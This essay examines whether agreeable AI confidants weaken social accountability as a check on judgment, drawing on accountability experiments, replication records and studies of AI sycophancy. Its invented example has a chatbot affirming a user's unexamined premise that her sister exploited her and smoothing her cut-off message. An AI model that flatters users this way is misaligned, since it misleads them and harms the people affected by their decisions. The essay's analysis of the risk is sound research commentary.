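# AI companions and the loss of social accountability as a check on judgment

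## What is the check, and why might an AI confidant remove it?

In social psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or conduct to someone else. Employees answer to managers, and most people answer more loosely to their friends and families. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, describe it as the link between individual thinkers and the social systems they belong to, a mechanism that enforces rules and norms. People who cannot give an acceptable account of their conduct face mild or severe censure. Because people know this, they sometimes look for flaws in their own reasoning before anyone else can find them.

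Advice and support are now among the most common uses of AI systems, according to *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), and the chatbots that give this advice tend to be agreeable. Some psychologists worry that a person who confides mainly in an agreeable AI may stop having to answer to anybody, and may make worse judgments as a result. The worry is plausible, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

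### A quarrel between sisters

In an invented case, Hannah lends her younger sister Beth $4,000 for an apartment deposit. A year later, Beth has repaid half and has just come back from a week in Portugal. They quarrel on the phone. Hannah calls Beth a parasite, Beth answers that she drove their mother to hospital appointments all winter while Hannah sent apologies, and the call ends. That night Hannah writes a message telling Beth she wants no further contact, but she wants to tell someone about it before she sends it.

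Suppose Hannah is seeing Martin on Saturday. He has been friends with both sisters since school, and she knows the subject will come up. She starts preparing almost without meaning to. She expects Martin to ask whether the sisters ever agreed on a date for repayment, so she scrolls back through a year of messages and finds that she wrote "no rush, whenever you can." He has probably heard about the hospital driving, and he will want to know exactly what she called Beth. By Friday, before she has talked to Martin, she has cut the sentence that accused Beth of theft and is less sure that she wants to send the rest.

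On Saturday, Martin tells Hannah that Beth lost two shifts a week in March and was too embarrassed to mention it, and that Beth's boyfriend paid for the trip to Portugal. He also says that cutting off a sister over two thousand dollars is mad. Hannah may or may not change her mind, but she now has two facts and an objection that she could not have supplied herself.

Suppose instead she opens a chatbot at eleven on the night of the quarrel. She tells it about the loan, the holiday and what Beth said about the hospital. She leaves out "no rush" because she hasn't looked for it and has no reason to. The chatbot replies with a paragraph on how painful it is when family members take advantage of generosity, a line about healthy boundaries, and a smoother draft of her message, which she sends at twenty past eleven.

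Martin is what psychologists call an audience, the real or imagined person or group to whom someone expects to answer. *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002) defines accountability as people's expectation that they will have to explain, justify and defend their self-evaluations to an audience of one or more others. The definition refers to self-evaluations because the experiments concerned the grades that students gave their own essays. In its wider sense, accountability covers any view or conduct, including a decision to cut off contact with a sister.

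Martin influenced Hannah through expected judgment and pushback. Between the quarrel and Saturday, she searched her messages and cut a sentence because she expected him to judge her. Psychologists call this searching pre-emptive self-criticism, which means looking for the weak points in one's own view before an audience can raise them. On Saturday, Martin pushed back by disagreeing and giving Beth's side.

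Preparing for a conversation and hearing the other person's objections can each happen without the other. If Martin had cancelled on Saturday morning, Hannah would still have found the old message. If she had run into him at the supermarket an hour after the quarrel and blurted everything out, she would have heard his objections without having prepared. The distinction matters for chatbots because a company can change their replies. A chatbot that asked about Beth's side of the story would give Hannah some pushback, but she might still have typed her account without thinking about how it would look.

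### Which AI, and what kind of agreement

Hannah could have opened a companion app or a general assistant. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed for an ongoing personal relationship with an AI character. General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are multi-purpose chatbots that many people also use for personal talk. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) makes the same distinction.

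The line between companions and other chatbots is blurry in practice. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* defines a "companion chatbot" partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The statute excludes some bots, such as those that only handle customer service, but its definition could still cover products whose makers never meant them as companions. For Hannah, the label matters less than whether the chatbot remembers her, whether she cares about its opinion of her, and how readily it takes her side.

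Social sycophancy is an AI's excessive affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image, as distinct from agreement with a false factual claim. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user's statement but still validates the user. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a paper on how to measure the behaviour, treats it as a way of preserving the user's "face", roughly the good image that people want to keep up. The paper counts accepting a doubtful premise without probing it as one form of this. Hannah's chatbot built its reply on such a premise, that Beth had been taking advantage of her.

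### The argument in four claims

The case for thinking that AI confidants remove the check comes down to four claims:

1. Audiences improve judgment.
2. An AI does not act as such an audience.
3. AI confidants push back less than people do.
4. Talk with AI replaces talk with people.

None of them is obvious. On audiences, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who did much of the research on accountability, told Beck (2017) in an interview that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that only rather specialised ones make people more self-critical. Hannah, for example, could easily have spent the week before Saturday building a case against Beth.

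A chatbot may also count as an audience. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from a long line of research holding that people treat computers as social actors, showing them politeness and reciprocity. People who are polite to a machine may also feel some embarrassment in front of it, and they may worry about who at the company can read what they type.

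Many human friends flatter instead of pushing back, and developers could train a chatbot to be blunter than Martin. People who talk to an AI may also keep talking to everyone else, so Hannah could use the chatbot and still see Martin.

The conclusion needs more than one of these claims, and which ones it needs depends on the part of the check at issue. To show that people lose the expectation of being judged, one has to show that audiences improve judgment, that an AI is not such an audience, and that the AI replaces people who are. To show that they lose pushback, one has to show that AI confidants object less than people do and that they replace those people. This second argument also assumes that objections help, which may not be true of every objection. Because each argument needs all of its claims to be true, it is weaker than any one of them. If three independent claims each have an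 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Both versions involve replacement. An agreeable chatbot could make Hannah more certain of herself even if she saw Martin as often as before, but that harm is different from losing the check, because she could still anticipate his reaction and hear it. Replacement does not require her to give up her friends, only to consult the chatbot first when she makes a decision. By the time Martin hears about the quarrel, she has already sent the message and has a decision to defend.

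### Experiments and effect sizes

Much of the evidence on these claims comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to different conditions, such as an agreeable chatbot or a critical one. A difference between the groups afterwards is then probably due to the chatbot rather than the kind of people in each group. In a preregistered experiment, the researchers also record their predictions, measures and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to measure ten things and report only the one that came out well.

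Cheng and colleagues preregistered three such experiments. Participants considered an interpersonal conflict, either from a written scenario or from their own lives, and received replies that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour (their "repair intention").

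Preregistration makes a result more believable, but it has no bearing on how big the result is. For that, psychologists often use an effect size called d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who used a critical chatbot average 4.5 on willingness to apologise, those who used an agreeable one average 3.9, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d is the difference, 0.6, divided by 1.5, or 0.4. Researchers usually call a d of about 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' scores overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average person in the higher group scores above about 69 percent of the lower group,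 and a d of 0.2 means about 58 percent. With no difference between the groups, the figure would be 50 percent.

### Perry's case for social friction

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, states the worry most clearly in the essay *In defense of social friction*, published in *Science* on 26 March 2026. The essay is a commentary on experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which Perry had no part. Perry writes in the abstract that sycophantic AI distorts social judgments and behaviours.

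In an interview for Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry said that asking real people for advice can bring social friction, because they may disagree, disapprove or take the other side. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," Perry said. This feedback helps people fit into their social world. An agreeable chatbot's feedback is distorted, and the more of it people get, the less they know about dealing with others. Perry added that the flattery is pleasant and people are not really aware of the danger, so they have little reason to look for a harsher listener. The experiments' lead author, Myra Cheng, similarly said in a Stanford University article (2026) that AI makes it very easy to avoid friction with other people, and that some of this friction is productive.

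Friction in this sense is mostly pushback. Perry's argument is about learning from how others respond, and it covers a longer period than a single decision. But it also affects expected judgment. Hannah could guess what Martin would ask because people like him had been asking her such questions for thirty years. Someone who had met far fewer objections would anticipate fewer, and might prepare badly even for an audience she took seriously. If so, losing pushback would weaken expected judgment too, though more slowly. This is an inference from Perry's argument, and testing it would require following people for years.

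Gu and colleagues argue that human conversation developed under reciprocity and social accountability, whereas talk with an AI is instant, compliant and largely free of consequences. They propose that habits from such talk may carry over into dealings with people, which they call "norm leakage", and that sycophantic replies may make it worse. They worry more about curtness and harsh judgment of others than about self-criticism, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how long such effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory.

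### People have always picked their listeners

An obvious objection is that people have always had ways to confide without being judged, such as choosing a friend who is bound to agree or keeping a diary. In *Someone To Talk To*, a study of how graduate students found support under stress, the sociologist Mario Luis Small rejects the common assumption that people turn mainly to those closest to them. In Oxford University Press' *How do we decide whom to rely on?* (2017), an interview about the book, he says people also turn to bartenders, hairdressers, gym partners and the person in the next seat on the plane.

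Small told Harvard Magazine's *The people in whom we confide often are not family and friends* (2014) that people often avoid confiding in those close to them precisely because those people are important to them. The trouble may involve the listener, or the news may worry them. Word may also get around, so Amy doesn't tell Bob because Bob would tell Charles. And people have more at stake in how those close to them see them. Small gives the example of not wanting to tell a sister about a borderline-unethical plan: "You care a lot about her opinion of you." Martin's judgment weighs on Hannah because his opinion matters to her and he talks to Beth. For the same reasons, she might prefer to tell her hairdresser. If Small is right, people were avoiding the check long before they had chatbots.

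The objection is a good one, but it treats very different listeners as alike. Georg Simmel (1950), in *The Stranger*, observed that strangers often hear confidences that people withhold from those closer to them. He connected this openness with the stranger's objectivity, and gave the example of Italian cities that brought in judges from outside because no native was free of family and party interests. A stranger can therefore be a severe critic. Hannah avoids most of the consequences by telling her story to the person in seat 14B, but that person may still say that two thousand dollars is a poor reason to lose a sister. She would get no such criticism from a diary, but also no approval and no help with the wording of her message. An agreeable chatbot offers the privacy of a diary and answers with approval, at any hour and for as long as she likes. The nearest human equivalent is a friend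 who always agrees, but that friend is not always available and may meet Beth one day.

Small also suggests that the act of talking probably matters more than whom one talks to. That may well be true of relief, and Hannah might feel better after any of these conversations. But the choice of listener could matter a good deal to whether she judges better. How much of the check she loses by telling the chatbot depends on whom she would have told otherwise. If at eleven that night she would have told nobody, or written three furious pages in a notebook, she has lost little of it, though she may have gained some unearned confidence. If she would have waited for Saturday, she has lost both the week of second thoughts and Martin's answer.

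## When does having to answer to others improve judgment?

Having to answer to others improves judgment under fairly narrow conditions, and outside them it can make judgment worse. Philip Tetlock explains this with his social contingency model, assuming that people want approval and would rather not think harder than they must. How they deal with an audience then depends on whether they know its views and whether they have already taken a position.

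Suppose Hannah has not made up her mind about Beth and knows what her listener thinks. The easiest course is to adopt the listener's view, or something close to it, a mental shortcut Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. If she does not know the listener's views, she can't do this and has to work out what a critic on either side might say, which is called pre-emptive self-criticism. If she has already sent the message, backing down would make her look weak, so she spends most of her effort on reasons why she was right, which Tetlock calls defensive bolstering. People can also mix these responses, for example by leaning towards their best guess at a stranger's opinion while still thinking through the objections.

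### Political opinions before four audiences

Tetlock and colleagues tested the model on 325 people, who gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, capital punishment, University of California tuition fees and a nuclear weapons freeze. One group learned that their answers were confidential and untraceable, and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. The others signed their names and learned that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them learned nothing about this partner's politics, while others learned that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

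The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Some participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts before they marked their opinions on rating scales, which the partner would see. The rest marked the scales first, so they already had a position to defend when they wrote down their thoughts.

Two coders then scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity, a measure from 1 to 7 of how many sides of an issue a person sees and how well they connect them. One participant scored 1 for calling capital punishment barbaric and saying they could not understand why anyone found this hard to see. Another, who felt that some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3 for raising two considerations without connecting them. An answer that scored 5 compared the viewpoints of victims and criminals, then supported the death penalty only for especially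 vicious crimes where guilt was beyond doubt. Nobody scored 7. Because the coders scored only the structure of the reasoning, a person could score high or low on either side of an issue.

| Audience | Average complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Average complexity, thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
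| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who had not yet taken a position, those facing an audience of unknown views wrote the most complex thoughts. Their average score of 2.05 is still low, well below that of the person undecided about executions. But scores varied little from person to person, so the gap of 0.49 between this group and the group with no audience is large relative to that variation. The reported test statistic implies an effect size (d) of about 0.9.

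Expecting to talk with a stranger broadened the thinking of undecided people, but it had the opposite effect on people who had already taken a position. Among the committed, those who expected the conversation thought more narrowly, scoring 1.39 against 1.64 for those who answered to nobody.

Taking a position narrowed people's thinking only when they also had to defend it to someone. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted some narrowing even without an audience, since most people like to feel consistent. But people who committed themselves anonymously scored 1.64, no lower than the 1.56 of people who had not committed themselves at all.

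People also conformed to their audience's views, but only if they wrote down their thoughts before marking the scales. On a 7-point scale where higher means more liberal, their opinions averaged 4.80 with no audience, 5.49 before a liberal and 4.37 before a conservative. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be almost automatic, which should have made it appear in both groups. They concluded that people moved towards the listener's views by imagining how the listener thought. If so, a person who prepares carefully for a sympathetic listener may end up more convinced of what that listener already believes.

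Most participants leaned liberal, so many of them could expect the conservative partner to disagree with them. The researchers also measured the share of each person's thoughts that fell on their dominant side of the issue. Before people took a position, that share was 0.82 with either no audience or a liberal one, 0.75 with an audience whose views were unknown, and 0.74 with a conservative one. On this measure, a conservative partner and one with unknown views were about equally effective at making people consider the other side, while a liberal partner made no difference.

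Accountable participants felt more nervous than the others (4.30 versus 3.11 on a 7-point scale) but also reported having more fun (3.93 versus 3.15). Social anxiety was one of the few personality traits that mattered. More anxious people wrote more complex thoughts when they were undecided and faced a stranger, and simpler ones when they had to defend a position against a conservative.

All of these scores come from before any conversation, when nobody had yet heard an objection, so they are evidence only about the effect of expecting to be judged.

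Complex thinking is not the same as good judgment, and opinions on capital punishment can't be checked against a correct answer. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reviews earlier experiments that offer better evidence on accuracy. In one, people who expected to justify their verdicts in a legal case remembered the evidence better and did not give undue weight to what they had read first. In another, accountable people predicted more accurately how others had answered a personality test, and their confidence was more realistic. Timing mattered here too. According to *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral dissertation on accountability, the legal experiment produced its benefit only when people knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves.

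### Why students marked themselves down

Judging oneself is closer to Hannah's situation than judging a nuclear treaty. Sedikides and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people rate their own work less generously when they have to defend the rating. In Experiment 1, 77 undergraduates wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, then graded it on qualities such as logic and style. Before the grading, the researchers told some students that they would spend ten minutes defending every grade to Chris Becker, supposedly a doctoral student with several writing awards. They told the others that their grades were anonymous.

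The students who expected to meet Becker gave themselves an average of 6.31 on a scale from 1 (an F) to 9 (an A), while the others gave themselves 6.82. The result is borderline because its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if accountability had no effect, was about 0.05, the usual cut-off.

The gap was far bigger in Experiment 2, this time on an 11-point scale, with grades of 7.71 for students who had to defend them and 9.43 for those who didn't. The researchers also told half of these students that Becker was a high-school senior. Students graded themselves somewhat more generously when they were told the reader was a teenager, but having to defend the grades lowered them whichever description of Becker students were given.

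Experiment 3 separated having to give an explanation from being identifiable. Of 150 students, a third expected to defend their grades to Becker under their own names, and their grades averaged 7.21. Another third had to write a defence that Becker would scrutinise without learning who wrote it, and their grades averaged 7.94. The rest had nothing to defend, and their grades averaged 8.27. The difference between the last two averages could easily be chance, so having to write a justification made little difference when nobody could connect it with its author. Sedikides and colleagues compare the anonymous condition to a religious confession.

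In Experiment 4, the researchers varied how judgmental Becker seemed. They told some of the 115 students that Becker was highly judgmental, would evaluate every sentence, and would record an impression of the essay in a notebook. They told others that Becker was completely nonjudgmental and would avoid forming any impression. Students who had to defend their grades to the judgmental Becker gave themselves an average of 6.37, compared with 7.78 for those who had to defend them to the nonjudgmental Becker. Students who had nothing to defend averaged almost the same, at 7.79. The students who read about a judgmental Becker also reported thinking more about their weaknesses as writers.

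Sedikides and colleagues conclude that accountability reduces self-flattery because people are identifiable and expect evaluation, which draws their attention to their own faults. Part of this explanation is somewhat shaky, because when the researchers asked students whether they expected to be evaluated, the answers hardly differed between the two descriptions of Becker (4.39 and 4.03 out of 7). Perhaps the descriptions changed how harsh an evaluation students expected rather than whether they expected one.

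A more basic problem is that a lower grade need not be a fairer one. The researchers compared the students' grades with each other, not with an outside marker's. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether students privately thought less of their essays or just wanted to avoid looking conceited. Similarly, Hannah may have cut the accusation of theft because she stopped believing it, or because she realized how it would sound to Martin. Her reason matters less to Beth, who would have had to read it, than the fact that she cut the accusation.

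### How accountability makes judgment worse

Tetlock and Boettger's own experiment made the extra thinking look less useful. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict, among other things, the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also learned that Robert played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, thought of himself as cheerful, and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of a separate group of students had rated each of these details useless for predicting grades.

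Useless details tend to make people's predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect. For example, a student who is also a cheerful tennis player seems less typically lazy or studious. The effect was stronger among participants who expected to justify their predictions, even though they had been told they could ignore the information. These participants also made more use of relevant details, such as Robert finding most of his courses boring, so caution does not explain the result. They used more of all the information but were no better at telling what was useful. In her week of preparation, Hannah could likewise give weight to a useless detail, such as the time Beth arrived late for a christening.

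Accountability can also keep people attached to a bad decision. Simonson and Staw (1992) studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a choice that is already failing. People who had to answer for how a decision turned out clung to it more, while those who had to answer for how they made it clung to it less. Tetlock and colleagues describe an older business simulation in which decision makers put the most extra money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Hannah has a sceptical audience in Martin, but scepticism alone doesn't guarantee better judgment.

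Conforming to an audience worsens judgment when the audience wants something other than the truth. Sluga gives the example of managers who rate their staff too generously because they will have to face them afterwards. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied advertising agency professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found that accountability did not always lead them to rely on the most accurate information, and could push them towards whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. According to Tetlock and colleagues, negotiators who must justify a deal to their own side find it harder to compromise because they want to look tough. Similarly, if Hannah has told three friends that she will not be walked over again, she may find it harder to accept an apology from Beth.

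*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or increases bias. It concludes that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, is more interested in how they reached the judgment than in the particular result, knows the subject reasonably well, and has a legitimate reason to ask. Many friends would not meet several of these conditions. Martin meets most of them, though Hannah can guess some of his views.

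### Answering for the process or for the outcome

People can be asked to answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Martin could ask Hannah how she concluded that Beth was exploiting her, or ask her in a year whether she is glad she sent the message.

Laboratory researchers have mostly preferred process accountability because pressure over results can make people anxious and defensive without showing them how to do better. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) quotes a comparison of such pressure to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. But it also points out that most of the experiments lasted a single session and used stable tasks whose answers the experimenters already knew.

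Chang and colleagues ran their own ten-month study, in which 1,850 people forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone in the main comparison received the same training. The researchers judged some forecasters only on accuracy, some on the quality of their reasoning and effort, and some on both. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a person's probabilities and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.125, because the errors on "yes" and "no" are both 0.25.

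When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, forecasters accountable for outcomes scored 0.28, those accountable for process 0.33, and those accountable for both 0.30 (lower is better). The advantage of outcome over process accountability was small (d = 0.23), but it contradicted the usual laboratory view. A separate group with no accountability did worst, at 0.41. Chang and colleagues caution that this group was not well matched with the others, so its score is weaker evidence that accountability as such improves accuracy. Forecasters accountable for process did write explanations that were more useful to other people.

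Tetlock and Mellers (2011) set out the cases for outcome and process accountability in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts. Judging people by outcomes can be unfair because outcomes depend partly on luck, and people can manipulate the figures. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on yearly earnings growth, adjusted the timing of shipments to produce it. Process accountability can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous.

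Judgment in a family quarrel can't be given a Brier score. Beth might forgive a cruel message or take offence at a kind one, and either could take years to become clear. A friend who wants to help before Hannah sends the message can ask only about how she is deciding. But Chang and colleagues' result is a reason not to dismiss asking about the outcome later. Someone who asks Hannah in a year how things turned out may teach her something about her judgment that explaining herself beforehand would not.

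### How well the findings have held up

Much of this research is decades old, and some of it has not replicated. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. The researchers followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They then tried a stronger form of accountability and again found no effect.

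Escalation of commitment, the tendency that Simonson and Staw were trying to influence, is itself in some doubt. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports that a study with 365 participants failed to reproduce a classic 1976 demonstration of it. Participants instead invested more in the more promising projects. A later preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for the 1976 results.

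Some of the reported benefits of accountability also look doubtful. A 2009 experiment suggested that accountability makes people less loss averse, or less inclined to give up a gain to avoid an equally large loss. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) found no such effect in two experiments, whether people had to answer for how they decided or for how the decision turned out.

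These are only a few replications in a large field. A systematic review by Aleksovska et al. (2019) found 266 accountability experiments in 211 studies published up to 2016. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, reviewed the workplace research since Lerner and Tetlock and describe the results as mixed. They associate accountability with both job satisfaction and tension at work, and mention a "dark side" that includes more stereotyping of older people and flawed performance evaluations. None of the replications above retested the 1989 complexity scores or the essay grades, which is the main reason those findings are in less doubt than Simonson and Staw's. The case for defensive bolstering should therefore rest on the complexity scores, with little weight on escalation.

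### From the laboratory to a confidant

The people who graded essays and predicted Robert's marks were undergraduates, and their audiences were strangers they had no reason to expect to meet again. Hardly any of these experiments concerned a personal dilemma. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Hannah cares far more about Martin's opinion than a student cares about Chris Becker's, which should make her prepare harder. But she also knows Martin much better, and people who can predict an audience's views have less reason to consider every side.

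With that caution, the experiments suggest that people should criticize their own thinking little when they know their audience agrees with them. Suppose Hannah has a colleague, Dana, who has never liked Beth and takes Hannah's side in everything. Hannah might expect to explain herself to Dana, but she would have no reason to look for "no rush, whenever you can." Liberals who expected to talk to a liberal were in much the same position, and their thoughts were as one-sided as those of people with no audience. Hannah's position would also resemble that of students who expected to defend an essay to somebody who would form no opinion of it.

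The same should hold for an agreeable chatbot, even if Hannah feels that she is answering to it. Replacing Dana with a chatbot should therefore do little harm to a person's judgment, because Dana was doing little to improve it. This assumes that Hannah knows the chatbot will agree. A first-time user might prepare a careful and balanced account, then stop doing so after the tenth warm reply.

The experiments also suggest that people may become more fixed in a decision if they learn only afterwards that they will have to explain it. If Hannah sends the message at twenty past eleven and then remembers that she is seeing Martin on Saturday, she is like the participants who marked their opinions first. She may still scroll through a year of messages, but now she is looking for Beth's worst lines. If she finds "no rush," she is likely to think of a reason to dismiss it.

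This second inference is less secure than the first. The committed participants in 1989 had only marked a rating scale, a much smaller step than cutting off a sister. They also knew about the coming conversation before they took a position, whereas Hannah may not have thought about Martin until after she sent the message. Sedikides and colleagues expect that people who learn only afterwards that they must defend a judgment will bolster it, but they did not test this. And since people who committed themselves anonymously showed no narrowing in their thinking, Hannah might stay fairly open to doubt if she never told anyone. What counts as a commitment is also unclear. Hannah could type "I'm done with her" to a chatbot, keep the message in her drafts until Saturday, and arrive either still undecided or with a position she has already begun to defend.

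## Does an imagined audience do the same work as a real one?

In the experiments on political opinions and essay grades, the researchers took their measurements before anyone met the audience, so in a sense every audience was imaginary. But the participants expected a meeting, just as Hannah knew she would see Martin on Saturday. For most decisions, no such meeting is planned. If people take care over those decisions too, they must have some other reason to do so.

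### The spectator and the generalised other

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that we judge our own conduct by imagining how a fair onlooker, whom he called the impartial spectator, would see it. He thought we learn to do this from how other people react to us, and that a person who grew up alone would have no more idea of the merits of their character than of the beauty of their face.

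The American philosopher George Herbert Mead gave a similar account in *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), compiled from lecture notes after his death. A small child plays at being one person at a time, such as a parent or a police officer. A child in a baseball game has to keep in mind what all the other players expect. Mead called the group's combined attitude the generalised other, and adults use it to see themselves as their community would.

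Smith and Mead differed on whether this inner audience depends on continued contact with real people. Mead thought that a self could arise only among other people, but that once it existed, a prisoner in solitary confinement for life could still converse with himself as he had with others. Smith wrote that the spectator within "requires often to be awakened and put in mind of his duty" by real onlookers, and he thought we learn the most from the least indulgent ones. He warned that our moral sentiments are most easily corrupted when a partial spectator is close at hand and the impartial one is far away. Smith was writing about nations at war and political factions, but his description also fits Hannah talking to her chatbot at eleven at night.

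### Holding a face in mind

In *Salient Private Audiences and Awareness of the Self*, Baldwin and Holmes (1987) tested whether an imagined audience could affect people who didn't expect to meet it. They asked 40 female undergraduates to picture either two people they knew on campus or two older relatives. The women later rated how much they enjoyed a sexually permissive story, and they tended to give ratings that the people they had pictured would have found acceptable. There was some evidence that the effect was stronger in women who had a small mirror in front of them, which makes people more aware of themselves.

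In the second experiment, 60 undergraduate men failed a difficult memory task. Beforehand, each had pictured either someone whose acceptance depended on success or someone who accepted him more or less regardless. Among the men made self-aware, only those who had pictured the demanding person judged themselves harshly on several measures.

Baldwin, Carrell and Lopez (1990), in *Priming Relationship Schemas*, showed people photographs too briefly for them to notice. Psychology graduate students rated their own research ideas lower after being shown their department chair scowling than after being shown another person looking approving. The photographs differed in both person and expression, so this result can't show whether it mattered whose face it was. A second experiment showed Catholic participants a disapproving face, either the Pope's or a stranger's. Participants rated themselves lower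 after being shown the Pope, unless they were relatively nonpracticing. The stranger's face had no effect. Disapproval seems to have affected participants only when it came from someone whose authority they accepted.

These experiments are suggestive, but as with the essay grades, a lower self-rating is not necessarily a better judgment. The women who rated the story shifted their ratings towards their audience's taste, which looks more like conformity than self-criticism.

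No independent team appears to have repeated either study closely. The follow-ups came largely from Baldwin's own group, and their results were inconsistent. In Baldwin's 1994 experiments, the name of a critical or accepting person changed how people rated themselves only when it appeared too briefly to notice or when people had been made self-aware. A 2003 paper by Baldwin, Granzberg and Pritchard used computer tones that participants had learned to associate with rejection or acceptance. Women tended to become more self-critical after the rejection tone, while men did the opposite on some measures. In independent work that was related but not a replication, Lamer (2014) found that emotional faces on a screen shifted people's self-esteem if the eyes looked straight at them but not if the eyes looked away.

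The wider record of this kind of research is poor. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues collected 70 close replications of 49 findings that a subtle cue changed people's thinking or behaviour. The effect was smaller than in the original study in 94% of the replications, and only 17% found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Twelve of the 18 replications that included an original author succeeded. Since 17% of 70 is about 12, the other 52 must have produced almost no successes, if any.

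That record should most lower confidence in the findings about glimpses of the Pope and the department chair. The 1987 participants deliberately pictured people they knew, which is closer to Hannah asking herself what Martin would say. Picturing someone this way very likely makes a difference sometimes, but two experiments with a total of 100 students can't establish how much.

### Eyes on the wall

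Pictures of eyes give people much less of an audience to imagine, with no name and no known opinions. In the best-known study, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and a colleague put up pictures of either eyes or flowers by an honesty box in a university coffee room. People paid on average 2.76 times as much when the pictures showed eyes, according to *Eye image effect in the context of pedestrian safety*, a later French study of the same effect. If pictures of eyes caused that difference, people would need very little to keep feeling answerable.

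Three reviews that pooled the later experiments reached different conclusions. Stefanie Northover and colleagues looked at generosity, which most of the studies measured by asking people to share money with a stranger or a charity. They found no significant effect on how much people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 people) or on whether they gave anything (27 experiments, 19,512 people), Northover wrote in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The effect sizes were 0.03 and 0.13, according to the magazine The Psychologist.

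*Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 people and found that images of watching eyes cut the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%. The broadest review, *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Ruibing Wang and colleagues, 2023), covered 216 results from 91 articles on many kinds of behaviour. It found a small positive effect of about 0.12, on a scale similar to Cohen's d. At that size, the average person who sees the eyes behaves better than about 55% of those who do not.

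Part of the disagreement may come from where the experiments took place. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, objects to books that say the coffee-room result failed to replicate, because he knows of no attempt to repeat it directly. People in the coffee room did not know they were in an experiment, few others were around, and most people were paying little to begin with. In a laboratory, people already feel watched by the experimenter, so a picture of eyes adds little. Nettle points to positive results from other field settings, including donations in a Japanese tavern and a campaign against dog fouling.

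His point about what a failed replication can show is fair, but some field evidence goes against him. *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect* describes three experiments in which researchers dropped 540 letters in 13 Dutch neighbourhoods. People were no more likely to return letters with eyes printed on the envelope. Wang and colleagues also found no significant difference between types of experiment or types of behaviour.

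Recent laboratory and online studies have mostly found no effect from an imagined audience. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues, in *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, gave 355 students $10 to split with another participant. Some students saw eyes on the screen first, and others knew that everyone in the session would see their decision. Neither group gave more than students who decided in private, even though the students whose decisions were public felt more watched than the private group (3.64 versus 2.74 on a 7-point scale). Students who saw eyes did not feel more watched (2.39).

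*Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies, with 260 and 256 people, who divided money in pairs while looking at either an Egyptian eye symbol or a cloud. The eye had no consistent effect, even on people the researchers had first made more conscious of how they appeared to others. In the second study, people who saw the eye were less likely to offer an exactly equal split (75% versus 89%).

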